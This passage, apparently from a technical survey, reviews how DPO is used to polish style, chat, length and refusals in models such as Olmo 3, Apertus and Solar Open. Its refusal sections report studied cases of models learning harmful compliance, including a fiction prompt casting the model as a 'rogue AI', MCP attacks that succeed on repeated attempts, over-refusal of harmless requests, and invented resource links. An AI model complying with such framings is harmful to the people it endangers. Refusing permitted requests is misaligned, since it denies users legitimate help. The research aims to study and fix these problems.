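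Working offline also let the team use judges that were too expensive to call throughout reinforcement learning. However, the planning pairs rely on one stronger and one weaker model, the same arrangement that transferred sycophancy in Olmo. The summary pairs are closer to a judged pool, since every model used for them supplied both chosen and rejected answers.

Chen and colleagues extended pass@k to graded scores to check whether DPO had prepared the model for reinforcement learning. Their measure, reward@k, is the expected best reward among $k$ sampled answers. On four groups of tasks held out of DPO training, the model scored higher after the two stages at every $k$ they tried, and its score kept rising with more samples. DPO had improved single answers without limiting the model to a few of them. This is weaker evidence than Olmo's ablation, because it describes the model before reinforcement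 learning and doesn't compare the outcome with that of a model that skipped DPO.

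## Polishing style, chat and length at the end of training

In Olmo 3 Think and Thomson, DPO prepared a model for reinforcement learning. Other developers train reasoning first and then use DPO to improve things such as tone, format, brevity and conversation. Using DPO late does not by itself ensure that it preserves a model's performance or changes only its manner, and the published scores are mixed on both points.

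### Why style suits preference pairs

No program can check whether a letter sounds friendly, and SFT on one reference letter pushes the model towards that wording when many others would be just as good. But a preference pair only requires a judgment of which of two letters is friendlier, which a person or a judge model can usually make without defining friendliness.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view in *Index SLM Technical Report* while training a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model for the Chinese video platform Bilibili. They found that preference learning helps most where the criteria are "discriminative rather than enumerable", meaning that a judge can use them to compare two candidates but nobody can list all the acceptable answers. For writing, the team scored sampled answers with its own reward model and built pairs from the scores. For instructions such as length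 limits, people built the pairs by hand. The team ran DPO last, after SFT, on over 100,000 pairs, including some on safety.

The team then scored both models out of 3 on about 300 prompts. Scores rose from 2.47 to 2.59 for writing and from 2.70 to 2.74 for open-ended questions, hardly changed for mathematics, and fell from 2.22 to 2.12 for knowledge. Li and colleagues call the knowledge score essentially unchanged, but it fell by almost as much as the writing score rose. Either DPO did some harm or the test is too noisy to confirm the improvement. The model is also very small, and the team compares it only with models from 2024 or earlier.

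The quality of preference pairs also depends on how well the judge compares answers. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) measured a judge model's agreement with human experts on requests to the Russian company T-Tech, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When the judge only compared two answers, kappa was 0.61 for summaries and 0.49 for other written content. When it first graded both answers against a checklist written for that request, kappa rose to 0.79 for other written content but fell slightly for summaries. Agreement on summaries was higher (0.68) when the judge saw the checklist and gave a single verdict. T-Tech used these judges for a benchmark, but many developers label preference pairs with the same kind of comparison, so a fair number of pairs about writing probably mark the worse answer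 as the preferred one.

### Solar Open's two phases

The South Korean company Upstage used DPO to polish Solar Open, its model for Korean and English. The model has 102 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active per token. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases after SFT and calls both reinforcement learning.

Phase A trains reasoning on about 200,000 prompts from mathematics, science, programming and agent tasks. It uses a variant of GRPO, with rewards for things like correct answers, working programs and completed tasks. Phase B switches to iterative DPO, with a broad mixture of data:

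- preference pairs on scientific explanations, creative writing and conversation
- safety scenarios from 38 risk categories
- cases of repetition, language errors and faulty formatting
- sensitive Korean topics, such as historical events and social issues
- agent tasks in which the model has to correct itself
- some of the Phase A data, to keep reasoning from getting worse

A program can catch some of these problems. Upstage, for example, uses pattern matching to detect repetition, but it relies on a reward model for writing.

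Upstage collects the data in a loop that it calls SnapPO. The current model writes several answers to each prompt, typically 8 to 16, and the system stores them with their log-probabilities. A separate job then scores the answers, using whichever checker or reward model suits the type of prompt, and saves the scores to disk. Training starts only once the scores are ready. The updated model then writes the answers for the next batch of prompts.

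This is semi-online training. Because the three steps are separate, Upstage can change a reward without generating all the answers again, or mix data from several subjects without running all their checkers at once. Park and colleagues explain the training step only for the GRPO variant, so it isn't clear how Phase B turns scores into pairs. The obvious way would be to pair a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring answer to the same prompt.

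Park and colleagues credit the KL regularization in DPO with preserving the model's reasoning ability. That protection is limited because the DPO loss compares the model with its reference only on the answers in the training pairs, so it can't penalize damage to mathematical solutions unlike those answers. The reasoning data that Upstage kept in the mixture covers part of this gap, and may well have done more than the regularization to preserve reasoning.

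The report doesn't isolate the effect of Phase B, because it gives no scores between the two phases. It also doesn't state how many pairs Phase B used. The finished model scored 7.51 on WritingBench, ahead of 6.61 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at its high reasoning setting, and the two were about level on a Korean chat benchmark (79.9 to 79.5). The finished model was well behind in programming on LiveCodeBench (74.2 to 89.9) and also trailed on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest (84.3 to 91.7). Either the preference phase or the pretraining data, which favoured natural text over mathematics, could explain the stronger writing results, and Park and colleagues mention both as causes.

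### Apertus 1.5 and the effect of a late DPO stage

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports the stage-by-stage scores that are missing for Solar Open. Apertus is a family of fully open models from Swiss research institutions, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Both models go through SFT, then RLVR, then DPO. For the 70-billion-parameter model, DPO is the last stage before release.

Xu and colleagues took the prompts from the DPO data of Olmo 3 Instruct and discarded the original answers. They had 24 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters, answer every prompt. A large Qwen3 model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. For each prompt, they paired the answer with the highest average rating, as the chosen one, with the answer with the lowest, as the rejected one. This gave 245,898 pairs, with an average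 rating of 4.90 for the chosen answers and 1.13 for the rejected ones. They chose such a wide gap partly because of the delta learning results.

The four ratings had correlations of 0.84 to 0.92 with one another, so the judge was close to giving a single overall mark. The models also contributed unevenly to the pool. Three small models wrote 73% of the rejected answers, and the judge's own model wrote 22% of the chosen ones. The pairs could therefore pass on other traits of these models, as happened with sycophancy in Olmo 3 Instruct.

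The 70-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs first and then had a round of online DPO. For each prompt, the current model wrote eight answers, a judge scored them for helpfulness, and the best and worst answers formed a pair. The 8-billion-parameter model went straight to online DPO, with 12 answers per prompt. For online DPO, the team used a newer and smaller judge that was better at recognizing the correct answer when the wrong one had the more appealing style. It scored 80.9% on a test of this ability, against 67.9% for the earlier judge.

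| Benchmark | 8B: SFT | RLVR | DPO | 70B: SFT | RLVR | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 20.0 | 20.6 | 32.7 | 22.6 | 25.9 | 59.4 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 80.2 | 85.8 | 89.6 | 83.5 | 90.8 | 89.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 35.2 | 39.7 | 44.6 | 38.0 | 45.8 | 52.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 26.1 | 31.2 | 37.9 | 38.3 | 49.7 | 63.6 |
| BFCL v3 (tool use) | 32.2 | 39.8 | 52.9 | 43.3 | 43.5 | 56.0 |
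| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 67.9 | 69.1 | 71.1 | 72.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 |
| Average of 37 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 54.8 | 52.2 | 55.3 | 61.2 |

RLVR barely changed the chat scores. DPO raised the larger model's chat score by 33.5 points, as one would expect from a stage meant to improve style. But it also improved mathematics, planning and tool use at both model sizes, often by more than RLVR had. Its main drawback was a drop of 8.5 points on BBH for the larger model.

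The team also tested the models in a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering. Although the DPO training data included no examples of this mode, DPO raised the larger model's average score in it from 54.7 to 61.3 and the smaller one's from 50.8 to 55.0. Better presentation of the final answer is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

However, all these averages come from benchmarks that the team consulted while developing the models. On six others that it had set aside, the 70-billion-parameter model gained only 0.7 points from DPO, compared with 2.5 from RLVR. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the gains were 2.4 and 2.0. These results suggest that the larger model's general abilities grew less than the main table implies. They don't cast doubt on the improvement in conversation, because none of the six benchmarks tests chat.

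This stage also took a fair amount of computation. Building the offline pairs meant generating about 6.2 million answers and rating each four times. In online DPO, the 8-billion-parameter model generated about 2.9 million answers, roughly three times as many as in its RLVR stage, although the team capped their length at 2,048 tokens. Each online run finished in under 12 hours, using 24 machines for the smaller model and 144 for the larger.

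The 8-billion-parameter model then went through one more stage, a form of self-distillation that comes closer to a finishing step. A judge model read each answer together with the Apertus charter, a published statement of the project's principles, and suggested improvements. When the model saw these suggestions, it gave different probabilities to the tokens of its answer, and it was trained to produce those probabilities without the suggestions. This was the last stage in the Apertus recipe and the one most concerned with manner. It also used the least compute, taking two hours. It raised the model's score for following the charter from 56.8 to 66.7 and its AlpacaEval score from 32.7 to 42.7, but MATH fell by 3.2 points.

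### Olmo 3 Instruct and the order of stages

Olmo 3 Instruct, the model that answers without a separate reasoning phase, went through DPO before RLVR. Its preference data covers 259,922 prompts and is meant to make the model better for everyday use as well as more capable.

The 10,000 multi-turn conversations in that data are synthetic. In half of them, a language model extended an existing prompt by writing follow-up requests. In the other half, the earlier turns were related questions or paraphrases of the prompt. The two versions of each conversation differ only in the last answer. If they differed earlier, one might have the better second turn and the other the better third, and it wouldn't be clear which to prefer.

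Ettinger and colleagues give the scores of the 32-billion-parameter model after each stage:

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, length-controlled) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 12.7 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 30.6 | 51.1 | 61.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
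| IFEval (precise instructions) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |

DPO raised the chat score by 27.5 points, and RLVR then lowered it by 9.9. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 2.4 points during RLVR. The benchmark corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, so a change in length is not an obvious explanation. RLVR included general chat prompts, but they didn't prevent the loss.

This is an argument for putting DPO last, as Apertus and Solar Open do, so that no later stage can undo its effect on conversation. But the final chat score was still 17.6 points above the SFT model's, and RLVR improved every other benchmark in the table, some by a lot. A late DPO stage can also hurt performance, as it did on BBH in Apertus. The two projects differ in their data, model sizes and versions of DPO, so finding out which order is better would require training the same model both ways.

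DPO raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 12.7% to 35.2%. Because a contest answer is either right or wrong, this again shows that DPO does more than change style. Part of the gain may still come from how the model writes its answers. A model without a reasoning phase can work through a problem only in its visible answer, and Ettinger and colleagues note that scores on AIME and MATH increase with answer length. If DPO taught the model to write out more steps, this change in style also changed which problems it could solve.

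An experiment with different sources of preference pairs suggests that chat style is easier to pass on than other abilities. The team started with a 7-billion-parameter SFT model that scored 23.8 on AlpacaEval and tried its older preference data, then new data from a pool of stronger models, then versions of the new data with a wider gap between the two answers in each pair.

| Source of pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of nine |
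|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 23.8 | 51.9 |
| Older preference data | 35.2 | 55.5 |
| New judged pool | 47.5 | 55.4 |
| New judged pool with a wider gap | 47.0 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 46.1 | 57.6 |
| Judged pool and Qwen pairs together | 49.8 | 60.4 |

The chat score rose sharply once the answers came from newer models. Widening the gap did not raise it further, but the overall average improved only with the wider gap.

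### Training a character's voice

Style and reasoning are easier to separate in models that write out their reasoning before answering. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) uses this to teach a model to speak like a particular fictional character. After SFT, the model occasionally planned the right style in its reasoning but did not follow that plan in the dialogue.

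DPO was the second and last training stage, after SFT. The developers generated the rejected answers by running the SFT model again without the part of the prompt that describes the character's vocabulary. In ordinary pairs, the two answers would also have differed in their reasoning, so the model could have reduced its loss by favouring one kind of plan without changing how the character speaks.

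The developers therefore gave both answers the same reasoning, taken from the chosen one. Write $t$ for the reasoning, and $y_c$ and $y_r$ for the chosen and rejected dialogue. The log-ratio of a whole answer is the sum of its parts, so the margin in the DPO loss becomes

$$\beta\,\big[\Delta(t) + \Delta(y_c \mid t) - \Delta(t) - \Delta(y_r \mid t)\big] = \beta\,\big[\Delta(y_c \mid t) - \Delta(y_r \mid t)\big].$$

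The reasoning terms cancel, so only the dialogue contributes to the gradient. This requires the loss to sum over tokens. If it divided each answer's sum by the answer's length, the two $\Delta(t)$ terms would shrink by different amounts and would not fully cancel.

The run was short, and the developers chose the checkpoint from step 150 for its style scores. The same method could be used for any style that should not affect a model's reasoning, though it can't correct a bad plan.

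### Keeping answers short

DPO changes length by accident more easily than any other aspect of style. Judge models tend to rate longer answers higher, and large models write longer answers than small ones, so the chosen answer in a pair is often the longer one. It was longer by at least 538 tokens in a fifth of the judged pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct, and by at least 564 tokens in a fifth of the pairs from the two Qwen models. DPO amplifies any consistent difference between the two answers, as it did with bold headings, so the model becomes wordy.

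The Olmo team dealt with this by keeping only those chat and multi-turn pairs whose answers differed by no more than 100 tokens. It did not apply this limit to the mathematics pairs, where a longer answer may contain necessary working. The team tried several limits and chose the final model partly by reading the candidates' answers, nearly always preferring the more concise versions.

Filtering lowered AIME and MATH scores after DPO, but RLVR then trained more steadily and produced a better model than it did from a wordier checkpoint with higher scores. RLVR limited the 7-billion-parameter model's answers to about 8,000 tokens, and Ettinger and colleagues suspect that a concise model fits more reasoning into that limit. If they are right, this is a reason to shorten answers before reinforcement learning, even if the rest of the polishing comes later.

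T-Tech had less success with changes to the data. Tsymboi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in several ways after SFT and measured its score on a Russian chat benchmark and the average length of its answers.

| Training | Chat score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 74.9 | 1,388 |
| SFT, then DPO | 85.1 | 2,064 |
| SFT, then DPO with shorter chosen answers favoured | 85.6 | 2,010 |
| SFT, then GRPO with a length penalty | 82.7 | 1,274 |
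| SFT, then GRPO with a length penalty and a stronger KL penalty | 86.0 | 1,220 |

DPO made answers about 50% longer, and favouring shorter chosen answers in the data hardly helped. GRPO was even worse when the reward model's score was the only reward, because the model began adding its own questions and answering them. The best chat score and the shortest answers came from GRPO with a stronger KL penalty and a reward adjusted for how the answer's length compared with that of a much larger model's answer to the same prompt, and T-Tech used GRPO for its production model.

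A filter removes one reason for the model to become wordy but does not act on the answers it later writes. A penalty in online training applies to each new answer, so it can reduce wordiness as it appears. T-Tech's rebalancing also seems to have been milder than Olmo's strict limit, which may explain part of the difference in results.

Another option is to change the DPO loss. Like Thomson, Apertus averaged log-ratios over an answer's tokens in its offline stage instead of summing them. The averages are much smaller than the sums, so the team set $\beta$ to 25 rather than a typical 0.1. For an answer of 250 tokens, the two settings are equivalent, because $25/250 = 0.1$.

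In tests on the older Apertus 1.0 model with 8 billion parameters, the best run with the averaged loss raised the overall score by 5.5 points, and the best run with the ordinary loss raised it by 4.1. The ordinary loss did better on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, scoring 37.7 against 30.2. But it lowered the score for following precise instructions from 60.1 to 58.0, while the averaged loss raised it to 64.1.

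With the 70-billion Apertus 1.5 model, the problem was that answers had become too short. RLVR had cut their average length in chat from 367 to 253 tokens. Xu and colleagues compared offline and online DPO from that point:

| | After RLVR | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (average) | 19.5 | 39.5 | 24.2 |
| Precise instructions (average) | 88.5 | 84.1 | 88.5 |
| Tokens per answer | 253 | 501 | 231 |
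| Degenerate answers | 10.6% | 10.6% | 2.2% |

Offline DPO doubled both answer length and the chat score, so much of the chat improvement may reflect longer answers. It lowered the score on precise instruction following by 4.4 points and did not reduce degenerate output such as endless repetition. Online DPO removed most of the degenerate answers, probably because the model's own failures appeared among the samples and became the rejected answers in preference pairs, but it left the answers short. In an earlier trial on the previous 70-billion-parameter model, online DPO with the smaller model's settings had cut answers from 280 to 160 tokens and coding scores from 60.5 to 44.3. The team avoided these drops with a lower learning rate and a larger $\beta$.

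For the released model it ran offline DPO first, to restore the length, and online DPO second, which brought degenerate answers down to 3.3%.

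## Teaching refusal and compliance with pairs

Developers also use preference pairs to adjust when a model refuses. A model can wrongly help with a harmful request, or it can decline a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, which developers call over-refusal. DPO strengthens whatever separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones, so depending on the pairs, it can make a model safer, overcautious or more likely to comply with harmful requests.

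### Two kinds of pair

In a basic safety pair, as *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes it, the chosen answer declines a harmful request and the rejected answer contains the harmful content. A second kind of pair reverses the preference for a harmless lookalike. In outline, one pair of each kind might look like this:

| | Harmful request | Harmless lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | How to get into a neighbour's email account unnoticed | How to get back into one's own email account without the password |
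| Chosen | Declines to help with the break-in and suggests talking to the neighbour | Explains the provider's recovery steps |
| Rejected | Explains how to steal the password | Declines because the request involves getting into an account |

The chosen answer to the harmful request is a safe completion, which offers whatever help does no damage. A plain refusal would also work.

A little algebra shows why a dataset needs both kinds. Suppose the model's log-odds of refusing are $b + w$ on the harmful prompt and $b - w$ on the lookalike. Here $b$ is its general readiness to refuse, including its reaction to wording that the two prompts share, and $w$ is its sensitivity to the real difference between them. The first pair pushes $b + w$ up and the second pushes $b - w$ down. The combined push is

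$$(b + w) - (b - w) = 2w,$$

so the model learns to tell the requests apart and its general readiness to refuse stays the same. With three harmful requests for every lookalike, the sum is $3(b+w) - (b-w) = 2b + 4w$, and the model also becomes readier to refuse everything. In real training the balance shifts during the run as well, because DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

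### When both answers refuse

Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the first section's example of likelihood displacement, shows what can happen when pairs lack this contrast. They took unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, had the model write two answers to each, and used a judge model to label every answer as a refusal or not. They always marked a refusal as preferred over a non-refusal. If both answers were of the same type, they used a reward model to choose the preferred one.

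The two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, already refused most of these prompts, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, and DPO had to make one refusal less likely relative to the other. Much of the probability the refusals lost went to answers that complied. On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell by more than half and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain this, because the only goal of the training was to refuse.

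The reward model didn't cause the damage either, since breaking ties at random gave similar results. Training only on pairs in which neither response was a refusal did the same kind of damage.

To find the risky pairs before training, Razin and colleagues compute a centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. A language model represents the text up to each token as a vector. Let $H_c$ be the sum of these vectors over the chosen answer and $H_r$ the sum over the rejected one. Then

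$$\text{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \|H_c\|^2,$$

and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the probability of the chosen answer. With made-up vectors in two dimensions, take a chosen refusal at $(2, 1)$. A nearly identical refusal at $(2, 0.8)$ scores $4.8 - 5 = -0.2$, and a compliant answer at $(0.5, 2)$ scores $3 - 5 = -2$. Long rejected answers tend to score higher simply because their sums have more terms, so the team used a version that corrects for length.

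Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates, but it meant discarding the other 95%. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, and keeping more brought the damage back.

Most of the discarded data would have added little to training. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have low scores, so a developer who already knows which answers refuse could probably get much of the benefit by keeping only those pairs. The experiment also shows a weakness of on-policy data for this purpose, because a safer starting model produces fewer answers that can serve as bad examples. DPO on human-labelled answers from a diverse set of models did not lower the refusal rate.

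### Olmo 3 Instruct's safety scores

Safety prompts make up about a tenth of the DPO data for Olmo 3 Instruct, 26,671 out of 259,922. They come from three public collections, CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, which also supplied safety examples for SFT. The prompts for reinforcement learning cover precise instructions, mathematics, coding and general chat, with no collection devoted to safety. Ettinger and colleagues report these average safety scores after each stage:

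| | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| 7 billion parameters | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |

DPO lowered the larger model's score by 3.2 points and barely changed the smaller model's, which then dropped 2.3 points during reinforcement learning. Both models ended below their SFT scores but well above Qwen 3 models of similar size, which scored 81.6 and 78.4 on the same tests. The smallest Tülu 3 model's score had dropped more during DPO, by 5.9 points.

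The Olmo team's many safety prompts may have had so little effect because of how the team labelled its pairs. Preferring Qwen3 32B's answer to Qwen3 0.6B's doesn't ensure that the chosen answer to a harmful prompt is a refusal, and neither does having GPT-4.1 judge the answers. The pairs are therefore comparisons of general answer quality on safety topics.

A single average can also hide changes that cancel out. *Where do LLM values come from* used a different test on the 7-billion-parameter model at every stage, examining the values in its answers and counting more refusals as safer. By that measure, SFT made the model safer and DPO made it less safe, although Ettinger and colleagues' average had risen by 0.4 points.

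### Tracing harmful compliance to the data

The interpretability company Goodfire looked for the pairs that caused such changes in two studies. The first, *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), found that OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI, refused certain harmful requests after SFT but often complied after DPO if the request included a formatting instruction. One such request was for a message of no more than 50 words spreading false information about a competitor. Without the word limit, both versions refused.

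The two researchers collected 150 requests that the versions answered differently. They fed both answers to the SFT model, averaged its internal activations over each answer, and subtracted the average for the refusal from the average for the compliant answer. The mean of these differences is a direction that represents the change in behavior. They then computed the same kind of difference between the chosen and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 DPO pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences aligned with that direction.

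In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen answer met a harmful or sexually explicit request and the rejected answer refused. Xiao and Aranguri changed the data in three ways, repeated DPO from the SFT model each time, and counted harmful answers to 120 new prompts:

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected answers in them | 78% |
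| Remove data from 4 of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

Removing the pairs did not lower scores on school mathematics, instruction following or XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Swapping the answers lowered the mathematics score slightly. Once the direction was known, the ranking cost about $30 in computation, compared with $500 for having a language model judge every pair.

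Some pairs in the dataset rewarded harmful compliance, but pairs at the bottom of the ranking rewarded over-refusal. In one of these, the user asks for a sarcastic critique of the inconsistencies in a children's television show. The chosen answer is a refusal on the grounds that sarcasm is not appropriate or productive, and the rejected answer is the critique.

Blank and colleagues had tried a similar filter against sycophancy in Olmo 3 Instruct, and it barely helped. The outcomes differed probably in part because harmful compliance is easy to see in a single pair, where one answer refuses and the other doesn't, while the signal for sycophancy seemed spread thinly over nearly all the data.

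### Predicting the change before training

In Goodfire's second study, *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the effects of a dataset before training on it. They used Dolci, the preference data behind Olmo 3 Instruct. They passed both answers in each pair through a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features, many of which match recognizable concepts. They grouped features that tend to occur together and, separately, sorted the pairs into topics.

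For each pair, a feature scores +1 if it appears only in the chosen answer, −1 if it appears only in the rejected answer and 0 otherwise. The team averaged these scores over a group of features, then subtracted the average for pairs outside a topic from the average for pairs inside it. Suppose the refusal features average −0.30 in stories about crime and −0.05 elsewhere. The difference is −0.25, so the team would predict that DPO will suppress refusals in crime stories. The subtraction removes general effects, such as chosen answers containing more features because they are longer.

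On Llama-3.1-8B, these predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how strongly the features changed during DPO ($R^2 = 0.9$). A version that made predictions for particular kinds of prompt reached an $R^2$ of 0.58. Many of those kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data, which is often too little to change the model noticeably.

The method found a group of pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, often ones presented as fiction. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the study, gives the example of a prompt that casts the model as a rogue AI in a fictional world without ethics, where it must find a drug dealer. The chosen answer plays along and the rejected one refuses. One model refused to describe an illegal handgun modification for a thriller before DPO on the full data, but tried to do so afterward.

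Bhalla and colleagues then compared models before and after DPO, using Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and both sizes of Olmo 3. The largest model trained on the Tülu 3 preference data, and the others on Dolci. After DPO, all of the models refused fewer harmful requests, but also fewer harmless requests and lookalikes, so part of the change was a general drop in readiness to refuse, the $b$ of the earlier example. The regression therefore also helped users with legitimate questions, which a count of harmful answers doesn't show.

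The best repair would raise refusals of harmful requests and leave the rest alone. Removing the suspicious pairs can stop the model from learning the bad lesson but can't teach the opposite. Reward shaping can do both. It replaces the reward $r$ with $r - \lambda s$, where $s$ measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted behavior and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Carrying the new reward through the DPO derivation changes the margin to

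$$\beta\,\big[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)\big] + \lambda\,\big[s(y_c) - s(y_r)\big].$$

For example, let $s$ be 1 for an answer that complies with a harmful request and 0 for a refusal, and let $\lambda = 2$. If the chosen answer complies, the pair is faulty, and the correction starts it with a margin of 2 instead of 0. Its gradient weight drops from 0.5 to 0.12, so it has little influence. If the chosen answer refuses, the pair is sound. Its margin starts at −2, and its weight rises to 0.88.

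Reward shaping was the only fix that fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests in all four models without raising refusals of harmless ones. It also kept much of the benchmark improvement from DPO. Activation steering, which shifts the model's internal activations towards a behavior during training, was less successful. Steering towards refusal on the chosen answers weakened the model's internal direction for refusal. Steering on the rejected answers worked better, because the refusals in those answers no longer trained the model to suppress refusal.

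The repairs did not fix everything the method found. On sensitive topics, DPO had taught Llama-3.1-8B to add links to resources, nearly all of them invented, and the best repair only partly reduced this. In another group of pairs, the preferred answers were stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, and the rejected answers were polite refusals. Hardly anyone would think to write a test for that in advance, which is the best argument for inspecting the data directly.

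The Allen Institute (Ai2) agrees in its own account of the work, published in September 2026, that these pairs caused part of the regression. But Goodfire sells a product built on these methods, and filtering has a mixed record elsewhere. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* ranked 25,000 SFT examples for an Olmo model with several methods, including variants of Goodfire's, and compared removing the top-ranked examples with removing random ones. The results were disappointing. SFT examples have no rejected answer to compare with, which may make the harmful ones harder to identify.

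### When the model reasons first

A reasoning model can work out the details of a harmful plan in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer. Anyone who can see the reasoning still gets the harmful content. Ordinary DPO treats the reasoning and the answer as one text, so training on a pair where the refusal is the preferred response also makes the reasoning before it more likely. The reasoning is usually much longer than the answer, so it contributes most of the terms in the log-ratio.

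*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) separates the two parts and weights each according to its effect on safety. If $t$ is the reasoning and $a$ the final answer, the idea amounts to a margin of the form

$$w_t\,\big[\Delta(t_c) - \Delta(t_r)\big] + w_a\,\big[\Delta(a_c \mid t_c) - \Delta(a_r \mid t_r)\big].$$

Most of the weight should go to the part that makes one text harmful, which is the answer when the reasoning is fine in both texts, and the reasoning when both answers refuse. In one experiment behind the method, switching off the neurons that mattered most for a model's reasoning made it reason much worse, but it refused almost as before. This suggests that its refusals didn't depend on thinking about the request.

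Other methods compare single steps of the reasoning. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), STAIR scores each step for both safety and helpfulness and builds preference pairs from those scores, while SaRO splits the reasoning into steps and favours early reflection on safety. ERPO runs DPO after SFT and adds a stage that shortens the reasoning.

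*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) measured what DPO adds after a model has learned to reason about safety through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). AI agents produced the reasoning for the training data by discussing written safety policies. The SFT checkpoint was both the starting point and the reference model for DPO.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (safe answers) | 96.0% | 97.0% |
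| WildChat (safe answers) | 86.0% | 94.2% |
| StrongREJECT (safe answers to jailbreaks) | 94.0% | 94.9% |
| XSTest (harmless prompts answered) | 91.8% | 80.7% |

DPO made little difference on two of the tests, where SFT had left little room for improvement, and raised the share of safe answers on WildChat by about 8 percentage points. But the rate at which the model refused harmless prompts rose from 8.2% to 19.3%. With a more usual way of selecting pairs from sampled answers, the model gave only safe answers on the safety tests but answered as few as 52% of the harmless prompts. Most of the safety gain therefore seems to come from the model refusing more often in general, which better-balanced pairs might have avoided.

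Safety training by imitation can also cause over-refusal. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested SafePATH and STAR-1, two versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that were safety-trained this way. Both became far more cautious about wording, and over-refusal on XSTest rose from 1.6% to 41.2% for SafePATH and to 36.4% for STAR-1. Yet neither reliably recognized harm. When the models had to piece together a harmful goal from fragments in a long text, 18% of SafePATH's answers and 45% of STAR-1's were still unsafe.

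DPO also had limited success in teaching agents to refuse attacks that look like benign requests. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) used 4,410 preference pairs to train a range of models, including some trained with GRPO, to refuse attacks of this kind that exploit the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Before this training, no model refused more than 25% of the requests under a strict count, which includes a request only if the model refuses it on every attempt. DPO improved most of the models, but their strict rates stayed poor. Average refusal rates were almost four times as high as the strict ones, so the models often refused a request on one attempt and carried it out on another, which means an attacker could succeed by repeating the request.

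### Other ways to train refusals

SFT on refusals is the simplest alternative, and it seems to have produced most of Olmo 3's safety. The larger Instruct model had its highest safety score before DPO began. SFT can also teach helpful answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but it never shows the model which answer to avoid, so many developers use it first and then add DPO. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) follows that order to make finished models, including Olmo 3 7B Instruct, safer in many languages.

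Another option is to train the model to reason about written policies before it answers. OpenAI introduced this approach in 2024 as deliberative alignment, which combines SFT on such reasoning with reinforcement learning. A model that understands a policy can in principle apply it to requests unlike any in its training data, and developers can inspect its reasoning for mistakes. The results for SafePATH and STAR-1 show that safety training for reasoning models doesn't guarantee this.

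*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three approaches on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters: plain SFT, SFT on reasoning that justifies a safety decision, and ORPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. Training on reasoning consistently changed how the models computed a refusal internally. None of the approaches achieved all three of the researchers' goals, which were a refusal mechanism that doesn't depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behavior that small edits can correct.

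Online reinforcement learning scores the model's current answers, so it can penalize both harmful answers and needless refusals as they appear. It also handles ties better, because GRPO leaves a group of equally rewarded refusals unchanged, whereas DPO on two refusals has to lower the probability of one of them, which is how Razin and colleagues' models came to refuse less often. This protection disappears if a reward model gives the refusals slightly different scores. Online training also needs a judge that can recognize both kinds of mistake in new answers throughout the run.

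Published recipes use different methods to teach refusal. DeepSeek-R1 was trained for harmlessness with reinforcement learning, and OpenAI used deliberative alignment for its o-series reasoning models. Olmo 3 Instruct was trained for safety with SFT and DPO, and Solar Open's DPO phase also included safety data. The 2026 recipes in Lambert and Timbers's survey leave out DPO, so their developers probably teach refusal another way.

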